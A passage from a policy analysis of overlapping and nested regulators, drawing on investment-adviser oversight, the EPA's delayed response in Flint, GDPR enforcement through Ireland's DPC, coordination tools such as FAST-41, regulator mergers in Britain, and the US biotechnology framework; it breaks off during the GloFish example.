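
Investment advisers offer a second test, because Congress moved some of them from one regulator to another without changing the rules. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 made the SEC responsible for many hedge funds and, to free up staff, transferred advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million from the SEC to state regulators, effective January 2012. According to *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019), policymakers discussed what the change would cost advisers in filing fees but ignored differences in the states' capacity to oversee them.

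The study followed 2,089 advisory firms that moved and 4,683 that stayed with the SEC, all with less than $1 billion under management. Between 2009 and 2014, about 11 in every 1,000 people who worked for these firms received at least one client complaint in a given year. After the transfer, the rate at the firms that moved rose by 3 or 4 per 1,000 relative to the firms that stayed, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

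Many of the additional complaints were serious. Complaints alleging at least $100,000 in damages increased by 55 per cent, and more clients accused advisers of breaching their duty to put the client first. Allegations of outright fraud did not clearly increase, so advisers seem to have become more careless or self-interested rather than criminal.

Complaints can rise without conduct getting worse. Reuter (2018), in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, noted that a change of regulator could also affect how often misconduct comes to light and how often a regulator suspects innocent advisers. If complaints rose simply because state regulators were better at encouraging clients to come forward, they should have risen most where those regulators were strongest. Charoenwong and colleagues found instead that complaints rose most in states whose regulators had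 fewer staff per adviser, slower budget growth or lower salaries, and among advisers far from the regulator's office. A one-standard-deviation difference in budget growth accounted for about 40 per cent of the average effect.

Advisers of the same size in New York and Wyoming stayed with the SEC, because New York did not examine advisers and Wyoming did not regulate them. A comparison using only these advisers showed much the same increase. Some other firms moved in the opposite direction, from state regulators to the SEC, because the assets they managed had grown, and complaints against them fell.

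State regulators also seemed less likely to follow up on complaints. The chance of disciplinary action after a complaint was about 3.5 percentage points lower for advisers who had moved, though the estimate is only marginally significant. These cases come close to neglect, since a client had reported a problem and the regulator had the power to act. The clients who suffered were mostly ordinary investors, who are probably less able to check their adviser's work.

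The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the transfer may also have changed how well the SEC supervised the firms it kept. But the pattern across states is hard to explain unless weaker oversight led to worse service.

### How many regulators, or which one?

Regulators' resources help explain both what happened to the investment advisers and why the same bank received a worse rating in a federal year than in a state year. For banks, concern for the local economy also helps explain the difference. The number of regulators cannot explain either result, and the advisers had one main regulator both before and after the transfer.

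The number of regulators may still matter for other reasons. A firm that deals with more agencies has more rules to read and more forms to complete, however capable each agency is, which is consistent with the higher overheads that Kalmenovitz and colleagues found. Two regulators can also hinder each other. Washington Mutual had about $300 billion in assets when it became the largest bank failure in American history in 2008. A congressional investigation, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, blamed the failure largely on delayed action due to inconsistent oversight by the bank's two federal regulators.

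The start of the bank rotation is the closest thing to a direct test of how the number of supervisors affects banks. Before it, federal and state supervisors both oversaw each bank in every period, and afterwards they took turns. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks that switched to the rotation with similar national banks and savings institutions, over the two years before and after the change. Banks that switched received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. Their expenses also fell, so the reform reduced their burden, as Congress had intended.

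This could mean that two supervisors are stricter than one. But the change also halved how often the stricter federal supervisor examined each bank, which alone could explain the softer ratings. The earlier argument for redundancy assumed that a second regulator checks a product in addition to the first. When a more lenient regulator instead does some of the stricter one's checks, the public may be less protected than under the stricter one alone.

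## Nested authority: when a higher tier may step in

When a weaker regulator does most of the checking, the public may depend on a stronger one above it to notice mistakes and take over. American drinking-water law and European data-protection law both provide for this. In Flint, Michigan, the federal regulator had the power to act but waited for months. In the European Union, one national authority leads many of the largest privacy cases, and other authorities can do little until it issues a draft decision.

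### Who acts first

In a nested system, the law gives each case to the lower tier first. The higher tier can set a minimum standard in advance, review the lower tier's decisions, or take over the case. The Safe Drinking Water Act allows all three. The EPA sets national standards, and a state can obtain "primacy", the main responsibility for enforcing them, if its rules are at least as strict and it has adequate enforcement procedures. Nearly every state has primacy, and Michigan has had it since 1978.

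The EPA keeps several powers over these states, according to *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018), an audit by the agency's own Office of Inspector General. It can demand information, attach conditions to a state's grant, order a water system to comply when the state does not act, impose its own decision on how to prevent corrosion, or revoke primacy. It can also issue an emergency order if a contaminant may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health and the state and local authorities have not acted to protect the public.

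A backstop of this kind improves safety less than a second regulator that checks everything itself. Suppose a state misses one dangerous water system in five. An agency that relies on the state's reports might learn of only half of those failures and step in on half of the ones it learns of, correcting a quarter overall. That would leave 15 per cent of the dangerous systems uncorrected, compared with 4 per cent in the earlier example of two independent regulators.

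Such failures happen partly because each tier waits for the other. The state assumes that the EPA will object if something is wrong, while the EPA assumes that nothing is wrong because the state has not raised an alarm. The threshold for stepping in may also be vague. An official judging whether a state has "acted" must decide whether ordering more tests counts. Stepping in too early can also offend a state whose help the EPA needs with other water systems, of which Michigan alone has more than 11,000.

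A case can also stall with one lower authority. If the higher tier may act only after the lower authority has decided, it can never take up a case that the lower authority leaves undecided.

### Flint, April 2014 to January 2016

Flint, a city of nearly 100,000 people, had bought treated water from Detroit since 1967. Detroit's water contained an additive that coated the pipes and kept them from corroding. The governor had appointed emergency managers to repair Flint's finances, and to save money they decided to use water from the Flint River until a new regional supply was ready. On 17 April 2014 the city's water quality manager told the state's Department of Environmental Quality that distributing river water within the next couple of weeks would be against his direction. The city switched to river water on 25 April without treating it to control corrosion.

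On 30 April the state department told Flint to test for lead over two six-month periods, to find out whether it needed corrosion treatment. The EPA later read the federal rule as requiring a large system to keep up its corrosion treatment when it changes its water source. In May the EPA's regional office learned that Flint had changed its water source, and on 15 May it received its first complaint from a resident.

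The federal rule sets two thresholds for the lead level that nine in ten tested homes do not exceed. If that level is above 5 parts per billion, a large water system must treat its water to control corrosion. If it is above 15, the system must also warn the public and start replacing lead pipes. Flint's first round of tests, which ended in December 2014, found a level of 6. Although this was above the first threshold, the state still ordered the second round of tests.

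In February 2015 a Flint resident reported high lead levels in her home's water to the EPA's regional office. A test had found 104 parts per billion. When EPA staff asked about corrosion control, a state manager replied on 27 February that Flint had an optimised programme. This was false, and on 24 April another state employee admitted that the city had no corrosion control treatment. The next day an EPA scientist told the state that Flint should have maintained treatment, and warned that actual lead levels might be much higher than the official results because the city flushed the taps before sampling.

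By 24 June the regional office knew of at least four homes with lead above 15 parts per billion, and a scientist there had written an interim report on the danger. On 9 July the mayor assured residents that the water was safe. On 21 July the regional office told the state that it had misread the rule. The state disagreed and asked for a legal opinion, but agreed to start treatment as soon as possible. Three days later the state reported a result of 11 parts per billion from the second round of tests. On 17 August it gave Flint six months to optimise its treatment.

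Outside researchers reported on 8 September that 40 per cent of Flint homes had elevated lead levels. On 24 September a local doctor released a study that found the number of children with elevated blood lead had risen by 90 per cent since the switch. The regional office did not formally request the legal opinion from headquarters until 30 September. In November headquarters issued a general memo on the rule, which was of little use because it did not address Flint specifically.

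By then the city had returned to Detroit water, on 16 October. It began additional corrosion treatment on 9 December. The mayor declared an emergency on 14 December, the governor on 5 January 2016 and the President on 16 January. The EPA issued its emergency order on 21 January, almost nine months after it had learned that Flint had no corrosion treatment and three months after the city had stopped using the river. Because the pipes were damaged, lead in the water stayed above the threshold of 15 parts per billion until late 2016.

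### Why the EPA waited

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2016) concluded that the regional office had enough information to issue the order in June 2015. The region believed it could not, because Michigan was already acting on the problem, which the region took to be a "jurisdictional bar". Under that reading, every new test or promise from the state was a further reason to wait. The EPA's 1991 guidance, however, said the agency should proceed if the state's response was insufficient and the state planned nothing stronger. But the guidance gave no examples or checklist for deciding whether a response was sufficient.

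The same problem occurred inside the EPA. In 1994 the agency delegated the power to issue emergency orders to its regional administrators, and its enforcement office at headquarters could issue them only in cases that were nationally significant or involved several regions. The enforcement office first received a formal briefing on Flint in September 2015 and recommended an order. The regional office declined, and headquarters deferred to it until January 2016, although the EPA's Administrator could have acted at any time.

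Habit may also have played a part. The EPA issued the vast majority of the emergency orders in its public database in Wyoming and Indian country, where it enforces the law itself and has no state to defer to. The database is incomplete, but it suggests that the EPA seldom used this power to step in when a state had not acted.

The regional office had also weakened its own sources of information. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that since at least 2010 it had let Michigan stop enforcing certain requirements to save money. For example, the state no longer penalised water systems that reported their test results late. Residents' complaints could have provided an independent warning. The region received 87 of them before the emergency order, 30 of which mentioned lead, but it answered with form letters that referred people to the state or the city, the authorities they were complaining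 about. Six replies took more than a year, and in 11 cases the auditors found no record of a reply.

The region's officials had some defence. The state had misled them in February, both rounds of official tests were below 15 parts per billion, and complaints about the colour and smell of water usually have little to do with lead. The officials said they had repeatedly pressed the state to act, though a state manager denied that the region had told the department in June to start treatment. The auditors were judging with hindsight, and one case is not enough to tell how often patience with a state works. But the state's false assurance explains only the delay before April, and the region used only one of the six oversight powers the auditors examined, the demand for information.

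An order in June would have come 14 months after the switch, too late to prevent the damage to the pipes. It could still have required the city and state to supply other water while residents were drinking from the taps.

The EPA has since agreed to track complaints and to set out the steps it will take when a state does not act. It planned to decide on that policy by July 2019.

### One lead authority for the European Union

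The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives each cross-border case a lead authority under a system called the one-stop shop. The lead is the data-protection authority of the country where the company has its main establishment in the EU, usually its central administration or the place where it makes its key decisions about personal data. A German can complain to a German authority about a company with its European headquarters in Dublin, and that authority passes the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

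The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection, and silence counts as agreement. If the lead does not accept an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, whose members are mainly the national authorities. The Board makes a binding decision by majority vote, so no single authority has a veto. In urgent cases, another authority can take temporary measures in its own country or ask the Board to step in.

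This procedure resolves disagreements about a draft but does much less when no draft has been produced. The Board issued no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary, *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The Board takes this as a sign that the authorities are getting better at reaching consensus. That may be right, since they issued 572 final decisions through the one-stop shop in 2025. But a case still waiting for a draft would not appear as a dispute either.

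### The Irish bottleneck

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the DPC leads their cases. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* reported that Ireland received 21 per cent of all the complaints that authorities referred to one another in the early years of the GDPR. European authorities issued €1.1 billion in fines in 2025, and four Irish fines made up nearly €531 million of that, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*.

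The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has been the lead authority for 1,927 complaints since 2018, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). About two-thirds came through authorities in other countries. By the end of 2025 it had concluded 1,519, or 79 per cent, which left 408 open. It concluded 208 complaints that year, 43 per cent more than the year before, but received 315 new ones, so the backlog grew by about a third. If the DPC kept concluding complaints at that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost two years even with no new ones.

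The biggest investigations can take much longer. The DPC learned of a data breach at Meta, Facebook's owner, in September 2018 but did not issue its final decisions, which included fines of €251 million, until December 2024 (*Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 annual report*, 2025). At the end of 2025, the DPC still had 53 cross-border inquiries open.

Critics have used figures like the 98 per cent in ITPro's headline to argue that the system fails against big technology companies. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) published its own statistics in March 2022, in *DPC publishes statistical report on handling of cross-border complaints under GDPR's One-Stop-Shop*, and said that most public commentary relied on incomplete information that lacked context. Both sides have a point, because they count different things. Most of the complaints the DPC concluded in 2025 ended in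 an amicable settlement, such as a company finally handing over somebody's data. A high completion rate for these complaints is a poor guide to how long it takes to investigate a company's whole business model.

The DPC also reports that companies are taking it to court more often over its inquiries, which would slow down any authority. Its incentives are another possible cause of delay. Irish taxpayers fund its budget, about €29 million in 2025, while most of the people whose complaints it handles as lead authority live elsewhere. Like the Brazilian counties upstream, Ireland bears the cost of action that largely benefits others. However, the fines go to the Irish treasury. The DPC has issued more than €4 billion of them since 2018, which is strong evidence that it does sometimes act against the largest companies it regulates.

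### Deadlines from 2027

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on how authorities must handle cross-border cases. Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, a law firm's briefing, sets out the main deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The authority that receives a complaint sends it to the presumed lead | 6 weeks |
| The lead proposes a simpler procedure for a routine case | 6 weeks after confirming that it is the lead |
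| Another authority objects to the simpler procedure | 2 weeks |
| The lead submits a draft decision in a routine case | 12 months |
| The lead submits a draft decision in any other case | 15 months, plus up to 12 more if the case is exceptionally complex |

A late decision remains valid, because otherwise a company could escape a fine when the regulator was slow. Regulators therefore need other pressure to meet their deadlines, and the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) provides some. When the lead authority extends its deadline, another authority can warn it that people's rights need protection. If the lead authority then misses the extended deadline, the law presumes that the case is urgent, which makes it easier for other authorities to take temporary measures. Courts should also consider missed deadlines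 when they decide whether an authority has handled a complaint.

The regulation also tries to bring out disagreements earlier. In all but the simpler cases, the lead authority must send the others an early summary of the key issues. If they cannot agree on the scope of a complaint-based investigation, the lead should ask the Board for an urgent decision instead of finishing the investigation first.

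These rules apply only to complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027, so they won't cover the 408 complaints already waiting in Ireland. The first 15-month deadline can't expire before July 2028. Until then there will be little evidence of whether the lead authorities meet it, or of how other authorities respond when they miss it.

### What makes a backstop work

The EPA could intervene in Flint on its own initiative, but only after judging that Michigan had not acted. The European Board can settle a dispute over a draft without judging whether an authority has failed, but someone must first refer the case. A fixed date helps with both problems because anyone can see when it has passed, and a regional official can cite it without accusing a state of failure.

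The higher tier also needs sources of information besides the authority it oversees. In Flint, much of the decisive evidence came from university researchers and a doctor. Europe's new early summaries should help other authorities notice a weak investigation sooner, but the lead authority writes them. Complaints are a useful check because the authority that first received one knows what the person alleged and when.

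Somebody must also have a duty to respond. Under the 2025 regulation, several authorities may be entitled to step in after a missed deadline, and each could leave it to another, as in Diekmann's game. It would be sensible to give the duty to the authority that received the complaint, because it has to explain the delay to the person who complained. The EU has avoided having to choose a lead authority for general-purpose AI models, because the European Commission alone enforces the rules for them (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

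Taking over every late case would overwhelm the higher tier, and lower authorities might put in less effort if they expected it to step in. Requiring the higher tier to review each case and answer in writing by a set date would take far fewer staff. Suppose the EPA had been required to state, within 60 days of any result above 5 parts per billion, whether it would step in. It received Flint's first such result on 27 February 2015, so its answer would have been due on 28 April, four days after the state admitted that the water had no corrosion treatment.

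## Coordination arrangements and mergers of regulators

Two authorities of equal rank cannot overrule each other, and there may be no higher body to settle their disputes. They can still coordinate their decisions, by means that range from a telephone call to a merger. Tighter arrangements generally take more effort to set up, and there is little good evidence on which arrangements work.

Suppose again that the cybersecurity agency orders the AI developer to keep detailed user logs and the data-protection authority orders it to delete them. The main arrangements would handle the conflict like this:

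| Arrangement | What happens about the logs |
|---|---|
| Informal contact | An official at one authority rings the other before sending the order. |
| Memorandum of understanding | The two sign an agreement on how long firms should keep logs, which neither can enforce. |
| Duty to consult | The cybersecurity agency must ask for the other's opinion, but can usually reject it. |
| Joint rule | The two write one rule on logs, which binds the developer. |
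| Lead authority | One of them runs the case and collects the other's views. |
| Statutory deadline | Both must settle their demands by a fixed date. |
| Single application window | The developer sends its plans to one office, which passes them to both authorities. |
| Merger | One organisation holds both powers, and its head decides. |

The list runs roughly from the loosest arrangement to the tightest, but the details of an arrangement can change its place in the order. For example, some duties to consult amount to a veto, and a single window may leave every authority as independent as before.

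### Informal contact and written agreements

Officials in different agencies talk to each other all the time, and Freeman and Rossi suspect these officials get a great deal done this way. One group of career officials from several American departments met regularly over lunch for 25 years to compare problems. Such contact requires almost no resources, but it can end when somebody changes jobs, and outsiders can't tell what the officials agreed. It also makes formal arrangements harder to evaluate, because the agencies were probably coordinating to some extent before the arrangements began.

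In 2012 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agencies' procedures, urged agencies with overlapping work to write down how they coordinate. It cited a 2011 audit that found seven of nine financial regulators had no written policies for coordinating their rules. The audit came three years after a financial crisis that critics had blamed partly on divided regulation.

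The most common written arrangement among American federal agencies is probably the memorandum of understanding, a short document that sets out who will do what. In 1954, for example, the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that normally only one of them would act against a company over its prescription drug advertising. In 2009 the EPA and the Department of Energy divided two energy-efficiency programmes, with the EPA leading on appliances and the department on buildings. Agreements like these should reduce duplication and neglect.

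However, courts generally don't enforce these memoranda, and an agency that dislikes one can stop cooperating. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits for power lines across federal land, and nine agencies signed a memorandum the next year. According to Freeman and Rossi, the memorandum had little effect. Companies still had to go from one agency to the next and faced long delays.

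The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended that each memorandum between agencies include measures of progress and a date by which the agencies must review it. It also recommended that a federal office assess the costs and results of coordination, starting with the most important cases.

### Duties to consult

Congress often permits or requires one agency to consult others before it acts. The EPA "may consult" other agencies before it registers a pesticide, though it could presumably do so without this provision. But before it issues general rules on pesticides, it must ask the Departments of Agriculture and Health and Human Services for their opinions. If they reply in writing within 30 days, the EPA must publish their comments with its response.

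The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has less freedom when it licenses a dam. It may reject another agency's recommendation only if it believes the recommendation conflicts with the law, and it must publish findings to support that belief. The Interior Department has even less freedom when it writes rules on coal-mining waste, because it needs joint approval and cannot issue the rules until the EPA agrees.

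The wording of a law doesn't always show how strongly a duty to consult binds an agency. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to consult wildlife officials about major projects, and formally leaves the decision with the agency. But an agency that ignores the officials' advice risks penalties and losing in court, so Freeman and Rossi think the duty can work as a veto in practice.

Consultation can bring in facts that an agency lacks or would rather overlook. It takes staff time and sometimes long negotiations, and both tend to grow as the consulted agency gains power over the decision. Biber points out in *The More the Merrier* that the relationship between agencies affects how easily an interest group can get its way. A group that wants to stop a project needs to win over only one agency if that agency holds a veto, but it has to win over both if either can act without the other.

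Biber also thinks that the results depend on agencies' professional cultures and sense of mission, and that researchers know too little about these. How well a duty to consult works may depend on whether the agencies want to cooperate. Shah (2019), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, raises the concern that coordination required by statute may blur the lines of accountability to the President.

### Joint rules

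Agencies can also write a single rule together. The most prominent American example followed the Supreme Court's decision on greenhouse gases. By 2009 carmakers faced three sets of standards: fuel-economy standards from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), emissions standards from the EPA, and emissions standards from California, which thirteen other states had adopted. The two federal agencies used different computer models to estimate the cost of new technology and operated under different laws. For example, NHTSA could let a manufacturer pay a fine instead of complying, but the EPA could not.

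At President Obama's urging, the EPA and NHTSA set up joint technical teams and issued one rule in 2010, with a target of an average of 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. California agreed to accept cars that met the federal standards, and the major carmakers promised not to sue. NHTSA used the EPA's research to improve its model, but each agency kept its own model, so they could still check each other's estimates, though shared data made those estimates less independent.

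Writing a joint rule takes a lot of staff time. Freeman and Rossi argue that this effort should be compared with the burden of two conflicting rules, which the agencies might later have to defend or rewrite, rather than with the effort of one agency working alone. Their argument is convincing for cars, because manufacturers wanted to build one fleet for the whole country. But the joint car rule is a single success, and Freeman advised the White House on climate policy while the agencies were writing it.

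Only 139 of the 3,572 rules that federal agencies issued in 2010 (3.9 per cent) were joint rules. Agencies seem more willing to write rules together when their political leanings are similar, since they have less to bargain over. Agencies that disagree strongly may therefore never start writing joint rules unless Congress or the President makes them, even though their separate rules are the most likely to conflict.

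### Surveys of water forums

Budgets rarely show the costs of coordination, so some researchers have asked the people who do it. In California, officials, water companies, farmers and environmental groups meet in many separate "forums" to negotiate over the same rivers. The political scientist Mark Lubell asked people involved in water management around San Francisco Bay to name up to three planning processes they took part in. Together they named at least 100, according to Maven's Notebook's *Complex water governance in the California Delta* (2015), an account of a talk he gave.

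Mewhirter, Lubell and colleagues (2017), in *Transaction Costs and the Perceived Effectiveness of Complex Institutional Systems*, surveyed participants in water management forums in the California delta, Tampa Bay in Florida and the Paraná delta in Argentina. About a third of those eligible completed the two American surveys, 319 people in California and 388 in Florida, and rated the forums they attended from 0 to 10. The average Californian forum scored 6.7 for fairness but only 4.8 for its contribution to better water management. The average Tampa Bay forum scored 7.2 and 6.1.

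The researchers reasoned that agreement takes more effort when participants are in conflict, know little about each other's interests or distrust the science. They tested whether people in that position thought less of their forums, rather than measuring the effort in hours or dollars. Those people generally did, but the importance of each factor varied. Confidence in the science mattered most in California and Florida, where participants already knew what the others wanted. In Argentina, where water institutions were newer and weaker, knowledge of the other participants mattered more.

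Mewhirter and colleagues conclude that new forums should meet often so that members learn about each other, and that established forums should invest in research. Newly linked regulators might also benefit from meeting often at first and investing in research later, but this is a guess based on a different kind of organisation.

In both American surveys, forums whose members attended more often tended to score higher, by roughly half a point for each step on a five-step scale from yearly to daily attendance. But forums tended to score lower when their members were busy with other forums, on all four ratings in Tampa Bay and on two of the four in California. A new coordinating committee may therefore weaken existing ones by taking up their members' time.

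These surveys were each taken at a single point in time, so people may attend a forum often because they already think it works, rather than coming to think so by attending. The ratings are also only opinions, and a forum can please its members by avoiding hard decisions.

Forums that included more kinds of organisation had more conflict, and their participants were more likely to say that one group's gain was another's loss. *Conflict Contagion* presents evidence that conflict also spreads between forums through shared members, apparently because people who have fought in one use the same tactics in the next. Inviting everyone may still be right, since excluded groups can take their objections to court, but arguments are likely at first.

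### Lead authorities and deadlines

The power-line agencies tried again with a new memorandum in 2009. The failed one had made the Department of Energy the lead authority, although other departments managed most of the land. The new one gave the lead to the Interior Department or the Department of Agriculture, the main land managers, for projects on federal land, and to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for other projects. It also set timelines and replaced separate files with a single record. It was sensible to choose a lead agency that had to make a large part of the decision, because it would have the relevant experts and a reason to finish. However, a lead authority can become the bottleneck, as the Irish privacy cases showed.

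The most ambitious American attempt to coordinate permits is FAST-41, a programme named after part of a 2015 transport law. A company can usually apply if its project costs at least $200 million, belongs to an eligible sector and needs an environmental review under NEPA. The agencies involved must then agree on one timetable covering all the project's federal permits and publish it online. They need approval from the programme's executive director to change it significantly. The director chairs the Permitting Council, which also includes senior officials from 13 agencies and two White House offices. Eligible sectors now include mining, energy, semiconductors and artificial intelligence, but the programme covers the construction of facilities, not the release of AI models.

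FAST-41 leaves each agency's legal powers and environmental standards unchanged. It makes delays visible and gives someone the job of asking about them. A company also learns when to expect each decision, which has some value even if the decisions don't come any sooner.

The programme grew from 33 to 85 active projects in a year, according to the Permitting Council's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Companies had applied for 29 of the 62 new projects, and the rest were added under a power, first used that year, to list projects in the interest of transparency. Six of the 52 projects that had gained full coverage at a company's request completed the process. One, a desalination plant in Texas, did so two months earlier than first expected.

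Finishing ahead of schedule is weak evidence of a faster process, because agencies help to write the schedule and may allow themselves extra time. Comparing covered projects with similar projects outside the programme would be a better test, but a difficult one, because companies choose whether to apply and those that do may be better prepared. Congress also put $350 million into the council's fund in 2022, and some of it went to agencies to improve their capacity to issue permits. If permits did come faster, the money might explain more of the improvement than the timetable does.

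The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, in *Permitting Council Improvement Act of 2024* (2024), reported that nobody had used the programme's procedure for resolving disputes about timetables. Agencies may have settled their differences before reaching that stage. But the committee wanted to let companies start the procedure themselves, which suggests it saw the procedure's lack of use as a weakness.

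A timetable also can't remove the work a permit requires. *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*, from the renewable-energy industry group ACORE, cites a Brookings Institution study of 13 clean-energy and transmission projects in the programme. Two of the largest sources of delay were the environmental impact statement and permission to cross land managed by one federal bureau, and a single agency can cause either delay.

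Evidence on other attempts to speed up permits is similarly thin. GAO's *Better Data Needed to Assess Changes in the Duration of Environmental Reviews* examined 18 legal provisions that could affect how long three federal agencies took to complete consultations and permits for highways and public transport. Officials thought some of the provisions had helped, but the auditors wanted better data on how long reviews took.

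### One window for applicants

The evidence is better for a much simpler task, registering a company. Before 2005, registering a new business in Portugal took 11 procedures at several public offices and about two months. The government then opened offices where an entrepreneur could complete registration in under an hour. These offices opened in different places at different times, so the economist Lee Branstetter and colleagues could compare areas that had one with areas that did not yet have one.

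They found that the offices increased the number of new firms by about 17 per cent and created about seven new jobs a month for every 100,000 residents. But most of the additional firms were small businesses in sectors such as farming, construction and retail, and they were less likely to survive their first two years than firms founded before the reform. The old procedures had mainly kept out businesses with modest prospects. The economist Miriam Bruhn found that a similar reform in Mexico increased the number of registered businesses by about 5 per cent.

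Portugal's success is a poor guide to approvals that need expert judgement. A clerk can check a company's name and issue a tax number in one visit, but deciding whether a dam will harm a rare fish requires an expert. A single form for all four authorities would save the AI developer some paperwork, but each authority would still have to do its own review. The developer would benefit more if the office sent the form to all four at once, so that the reviews ran in parallel.

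### What a merger changes

A merger can end some disputes over jurisdiction, but those who benefit from the existing division usually resist one. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered merging the two main regulators of American securities and derivatives markets but left them separate. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argue that Congress confused overlap with a lack of coordination when it restructured bank regulation, with harmful results.

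The attacks of September 2001 made a much larger merger possible. More than forty federal agencies had a role in homeland security, and Congress moved all or part of 22 of them into a new Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003. Freeman and Rossi call it highly debatable whether this made the work more efficient or effective. Agencies continued to argue over who should investigate drug trafficking, and auditors warned that the arrangements could lead to duplicate investigations and put officers at risk. The merger could not settle some of those disputes because they involved agencies outside the department, such as the Drug Enforcement Administration.

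Freeman and Rossi conclude from cases like this that merging the financial regulators would turn a coordination problem between agencies into one inside an agency. The specialists would still have to share information, and outsiders might find it harder to see when they failed to.

Britain has tried both arrangements. In 1997 the government decided to merge nine financial regulators into the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which received its full powers in 2001. The FSA supervised both banks' financial strength and firms' treatment of their customers. In 2007 the bank Northern Rock suffered a run, and an internal review found serious failings in how the FSA had supervised it. After the much larger collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA concluded that it had paid too little attention to banks' capital and liquidity, partly because it was concentrating on the treatment of customers.

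In 2013 Parliament replaced the FSA with two authorities. The Prudential Regulation Authority, within the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises conduct. A large bank answers to both, so the two authorities need some of the looser arrangements described above. The law requires them to coordinate and maintain a memorandum of understanding. It also lets the Prudential Regulation Authority block certain actions by the Financial Conduct Authority that it thinks would threaten financial stability.

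This history supports Freeman and Rossi's point that a single regulator can neglect one of its tasks, much as separate regulators can neglect a shared one. It does not show that the merger caused the FSA's failures. American regulators had stayed divided and did not prevent the crisis either, and Britain still divided responsibility for financial stability among the FSA, the Bank of England and the Treasury.

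Their argument understates how much a merger can help when two regulators must both approve something. A dispute between independent authorities can go unresolved for years, but if they become divisions of one organisation, its head can settle it. The head also has reason to consider the total burden on an applicant, as the single owner of the car park does. This benefit disappears if each division keeps its own right to refuse, because the applicant still needs both approvals.

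Merging authorities is less useful where they hold parallel powers and can correct each other's mistakes. In a merged regulator, a bad decision by its head may affect every check at once. Consultation or a memorandum of understanding can reduce duplication while keeping both authorities.

### Britain's new single regulators

British governments have recently returned to the idea of single regulators, in three different forms. In July 2025 an independent commission led by Sir Jon Cunliffe recommended one water regulator for England, combining Ofwat, which regulates companies' prices and finances, with the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the water functions of two environmental bodies. The government accepted the recommendation and published its reform plans in January 2026. This is a full merger of tasks that can conflict, since cleaner rivers usually mean higher bills, and the new regulator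 will have to make that trade-off internally.

Construction regulation is changing more gradually. The government accepted the Grenfell inquiry's recommendation of a single regulator, and as a first step it moved the Building Safety Regulator from the Health and Safety Executive into a new body in January 2026. The regulator's record before the move shows that concentrating authority does not guarantee speed. It alone approves plans for new high-rise housing in England, and in 2025 many applications took several times as long as its 12-week target. The delays were partly due to a shortage of specialist staff and poorly prepared applications, and a merger alone would not fix either problem.

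In November 2025, a government taskforce proposed a commission that would make final decisions on nuclear power across the various regulators and planning bodies. The government endorsed the taskforce's recommendations in principle that month. Specialists in separate organisations could still examine the same plant, but a developer would no longer need each organisation's consent, which would directly address the problem of multiple vetoes. How much safety this preserves will depend on whether the commission has to publish the specialists' objections when it overrules them.

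## Biotechnology and driverless cars: two technologies with several regulators

When a new technology appears, a government can create a new regulator for it or leave it to existing ones. The United States left genetic engineering to existing agencies in 1986, and California later did the same with driverless cars. Having several regulators sometimes made companies wait, and sometimes let one regulator catch what another had missed. But politics, local opposition and mistakes by a single agency caused much of the delay that critics might blame on the number of regulators.

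### Dividing biotechnology by use

In 1984 a White House working group asked whether laws written for ordinary crops, drugs and pesticides could also cover genetically engineered ones. It decided they mostly could. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), existing laws could protect the public sooner than new ones, and engineered products had so many uses that no single law seemed to fit them all.

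The Framework therefore assigns each product to an agency based on its intended use. The FDA reviews drugs and most foods, and the EPA reviews microbes that kill pests. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews plants through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). Where possible, a single agency was to handle each use. Where two had a role, one would usually lead. For example, the EPA led on a pest-killing microbe even if APHIS also had to issue a permit because the microbe could harm plants.

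A committee of officials was supposed to keep the agencies consistent, but Hoffmann (1989) noted that it lacked the supervisory powers of a board proposed earlier. Fogelman, another early critic, warned that companies might seek out the most lenient agency. Delay could also set an outdoor experiment back a year if it missed its season.

The Framework gave the agencies no new powers, so each still reviews only what its own statutes cover. For example, APHIS asks whether an engineered plant is a plant pest, and if it isn't, APHIS says its inquiry ends there. Several agencies can therefore review a product and still leave a legal gap.

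### A fish the FDA left alone

The GloFish is a zebra fish with added coral genes that make it glow red under certain lights. In autumn 2003 its maker, Yorktown Technologies, asked the FDA for its views. The FDA could have a role because an inserted gene can count as an animal drug, which the law treats as unsafe until the agency approves it. FDA staff read the company's published material and consulted APHIS. On 9 December the FDA announced that it found "no reason to regulate" the fish, because people don't eat aquarium fish and the agency saw no evidence that this one threatened the environment more than ordinary zebra fish did.

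California's Fish and Game Commission banned sales of GloFish on 4 December, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *GloFish zoom to market*. The sellers planned to start selling them in every other state on 5 January, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported.

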